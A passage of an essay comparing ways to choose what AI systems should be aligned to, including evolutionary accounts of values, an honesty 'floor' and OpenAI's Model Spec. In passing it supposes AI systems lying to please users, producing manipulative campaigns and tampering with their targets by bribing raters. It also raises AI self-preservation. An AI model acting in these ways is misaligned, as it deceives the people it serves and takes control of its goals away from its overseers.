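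Supporters of pluralistic alignment don't propose to represent every view. Sorensen and colleagues, for example, exclude unreasonable and hateful responses. Kazeev and Phan accept such limits but think the field treats them as secondary. They want developers to set the limits first, state them openly, and allow pluralism only within them. Either way, a pluralistic system needs some standard that doesn't come from counting opinions.

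### Values as products of evolution

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post on LessWrong, defines human values as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people prefer. Some of these serve the individual, such as wanting all the money in the bank. Others help people live in groups, such as the sense of fairness that makes them leave the money alone. The post proposes this definition as a clearer starting point for value learning than Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition.

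According to the post, evolution provides only a *partial ordering* of outcomes, which ranks some pairs and leaves others open. Suppose there are three possible futures, in which everyone eats vanilla, everyone eats pistachio, or everyone is dead. There are six ways to rank them without ties. Human intuitions rule out the four in which death isn't last, but leave open which flavour comes first. An AI system could use any ranking that agrees with the partial ordering.

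This definition includes the general liking for sugar and fat but leaves the choice of flavour to each person. It also leaves open moral questions on which people's intuitions differ, unless the differences follow a pattern. For example, if people who grew up in dangerous times consistently cared more about social cohesion, the definition would include that tendency. The post applies the sense of fairness to the whole of today's trading world, so all humans' interests count equally and pets' interests count to some extent. It doesn't mention pigs, and Anna and Tom disagree about whether to include them.

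One commenter objected that evolved motives include ambition and the desire to dominate, which would be dangerous in a powerful AI system. They added that people evolved to favour their own tribe, and that concern for everyone is a late and unusual development. The author agreed that a system shouldn't copy every human motive. An aligned system would value human survival without wanting to survive for its own sake, since the author regards AI systems as tools that exist for people's benefit, as a dam exists for the beaver's. This is a good answer about self-preservation but a weaker one about tribalism, because people evolved to be fair within a group, and biology alone doesn't show that all eight billion people form a single group.

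The author also admits that much of evolutionary psychology still consists of plausible stories, and that the theory can't resolve conflicts within a person, such as between loving sugar and fat and wanting to avoid diabetes. Societies let people eat what they like when the stakes are low, and add warnings and social pressure when they are higher. For serious cases, the author resorts to asking what people would want if they knew more, which is close to the proposal the definition was meant to replace.

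### Aspirations instead of preferences

Kazeev and Phan think AI systems should do what people say they want from AI, even when people reward something else, as when someone asks for the truth but prefers a flattering reply. They therefore propose a "floor" that no one's preferences can override. The system would aim for competence, which means solving the user's problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful.

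Kazeev and Phan make honesty a constraint, so that a system can't trade it against other goods. Suppose a runner's training is going badly. Falsely telling her that she is on course to finish a marathon would improve her chances, which is worth 10 points, while an honest but encouraging answer is worth 5. If dishonesty only carried a 4-point penalty, the lie would still score higher, with 6 points to 5. A constraint rules out the lie, however much good it would do. Kazeev and Phan regard lying to please people and lying for their own good as two versions of the same fault. If no helpful reply meets the constraints, the system can always refuse to answer.

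Above the floor, they want AI systems to adapt to people. They would have systems follow local custom on language, date formats and assumptions about someone's diet, but not on imperial units, which they call "an offense against science and common sense". When neither side of a disagreement breaches the floor and no external test shows that one side is right, as with how to balance economic growth against conservation, the system should present a range of views. The disagreement about ham seems to be of this kind, so the proposal would serve Tom and Anna much as Overton pluralism does.

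The floor does override local opinion on some questions. A system with this floor would not help anyone arrange a bribe, even where bribery is normal. In surveys in Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. Richer countries have similar problems, since 68% of Europeans agree that bribery or connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

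Critics may say that the floor is a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that their defence of it comes from a particular tradition, but reply that each part has a test that doesn't depend on opinion. For example, a claim's accuracy can be checked against the facts, and the competence of advice against its results. This reply is convincing for accuracy, but it doesn't explain why these tests should override people's other values. The floor may also exclude less than Kazeev and Phan hope. They say that such commitments keep an AI system from endorsing caste segregation and domestic violence. But hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and someone can favour marriage within a caste without saying anything false. To rule out such views, the floor seems to need a further moral judgment about harm or equality.

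### Does the target matter yet?

Wentworth thinks arguments of this kind mostly distract from the unsolved problem of how to point a mind at any target. In his comment under *The ambiguity of "human values" is a feature, not a bug*, he compares them to a committee planning a nuclear power plant that spends most of its time on the colour of the bicycle shed, because everyone feels qualified to discuss paint. People can argue about values for years without reality proving them wrong. Collin Burns and colleagues took a similar position in a 2023 paper that Smart and colleagues quote. They assumed that researchers could align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without first solving the philosophy of human values.

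This seems right about the worst outcomes. If a system might kill everyone, the difference between role norms and a moral graph hardly matters, because both forbid it. Engineers can also work on how to give a system any goal without knowing which one people will choose.

Smart and colleagues reply that people already use these systems, and that temporary choices tend to become permanent. For example, the European Parliament uses Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives. Smart and colleagues say the Parliament chose these models because Anthropic claimed that its training method aligns them with human values. If developers keep postponing the question of what values are, the narrow answer built into current training may become the standard one.

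Klingefjord and colleagues give another reason not to wait. A system can pursue its target perfectly and still do harm if someone has tampered with the target, so better methods of making it pursue the target wouldn't help. People who want to control a powerful system could bribe the raters or campaign to change what they say, and an AI system could do the same.

The technical problem and the choice of target are partly separate, and researchers can work on both. Wentworth's argument is a good reason to put more effort into the technical problem, but not to assume that choosing a target will be easy once someone has solved it.

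### OpenAI's Model Spec

A company that sells AI systems has to choose some target now. OpenAI describes its choice in the Model Spec, a public document about how it wants its models to behave, revised on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the new version's five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. These are standards for how a model should act rather than a list of what humans value.

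OpenAI's approach is founded on faithfulness to human intent, which it describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". The company sets firm boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. A "chain of command" determines which instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models also need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. But the approach starts from what the people being served intend, within fixed limits, rather than from a theory of what humans in general value.

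The Spec combines parts of several proposals. Like a waiter, the model serves a particular person and follows social and professional norms. (The document now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant", according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.) Like Kazeev and Phan's floor, the boundaries hold whatever the user wants. A model that followed the Spec would presumably order vanilla for Maria, using her earlier conversations as evidence of what she likes. It could help Tom with his ham and Anna with her leaflet without having to decide which of them is right.

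Klingefjord and colleagues argued in 2024 that doing what users intend isn't enough. If rival political parties have similar models, a model that faithfully helps one party win votes may be pushed to develop campaigns so persuasive that they damage public debate. The new Spec partly answers this by requiring models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and to strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, which should exclude manipulation. It is less clear how this would help if each party's campaign were acceptable by itself but the campaigns together did harm.

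OpenAI also decides where the boundaries are. Publishing them lets others criticise them, but Klingefjord and colleagues set a higher standard. They say the people a model affects should recognise and endorse the values behind it.

How the Spec deals with difficult cases depends partly on its examples. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a blog review, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar in philosophy and practice to the old one, which he thinks was solid. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when those considerations conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues make a related complaint that written principles in general rarely show which principle should take priority in a particular situation.

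Models may not follow even a clear document. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters, OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet the updated Spec and is exploring new ways to train them. That gives Wentworth's view some support, since OpenAI has chosen its target but is still working out how to make its models pursue it.
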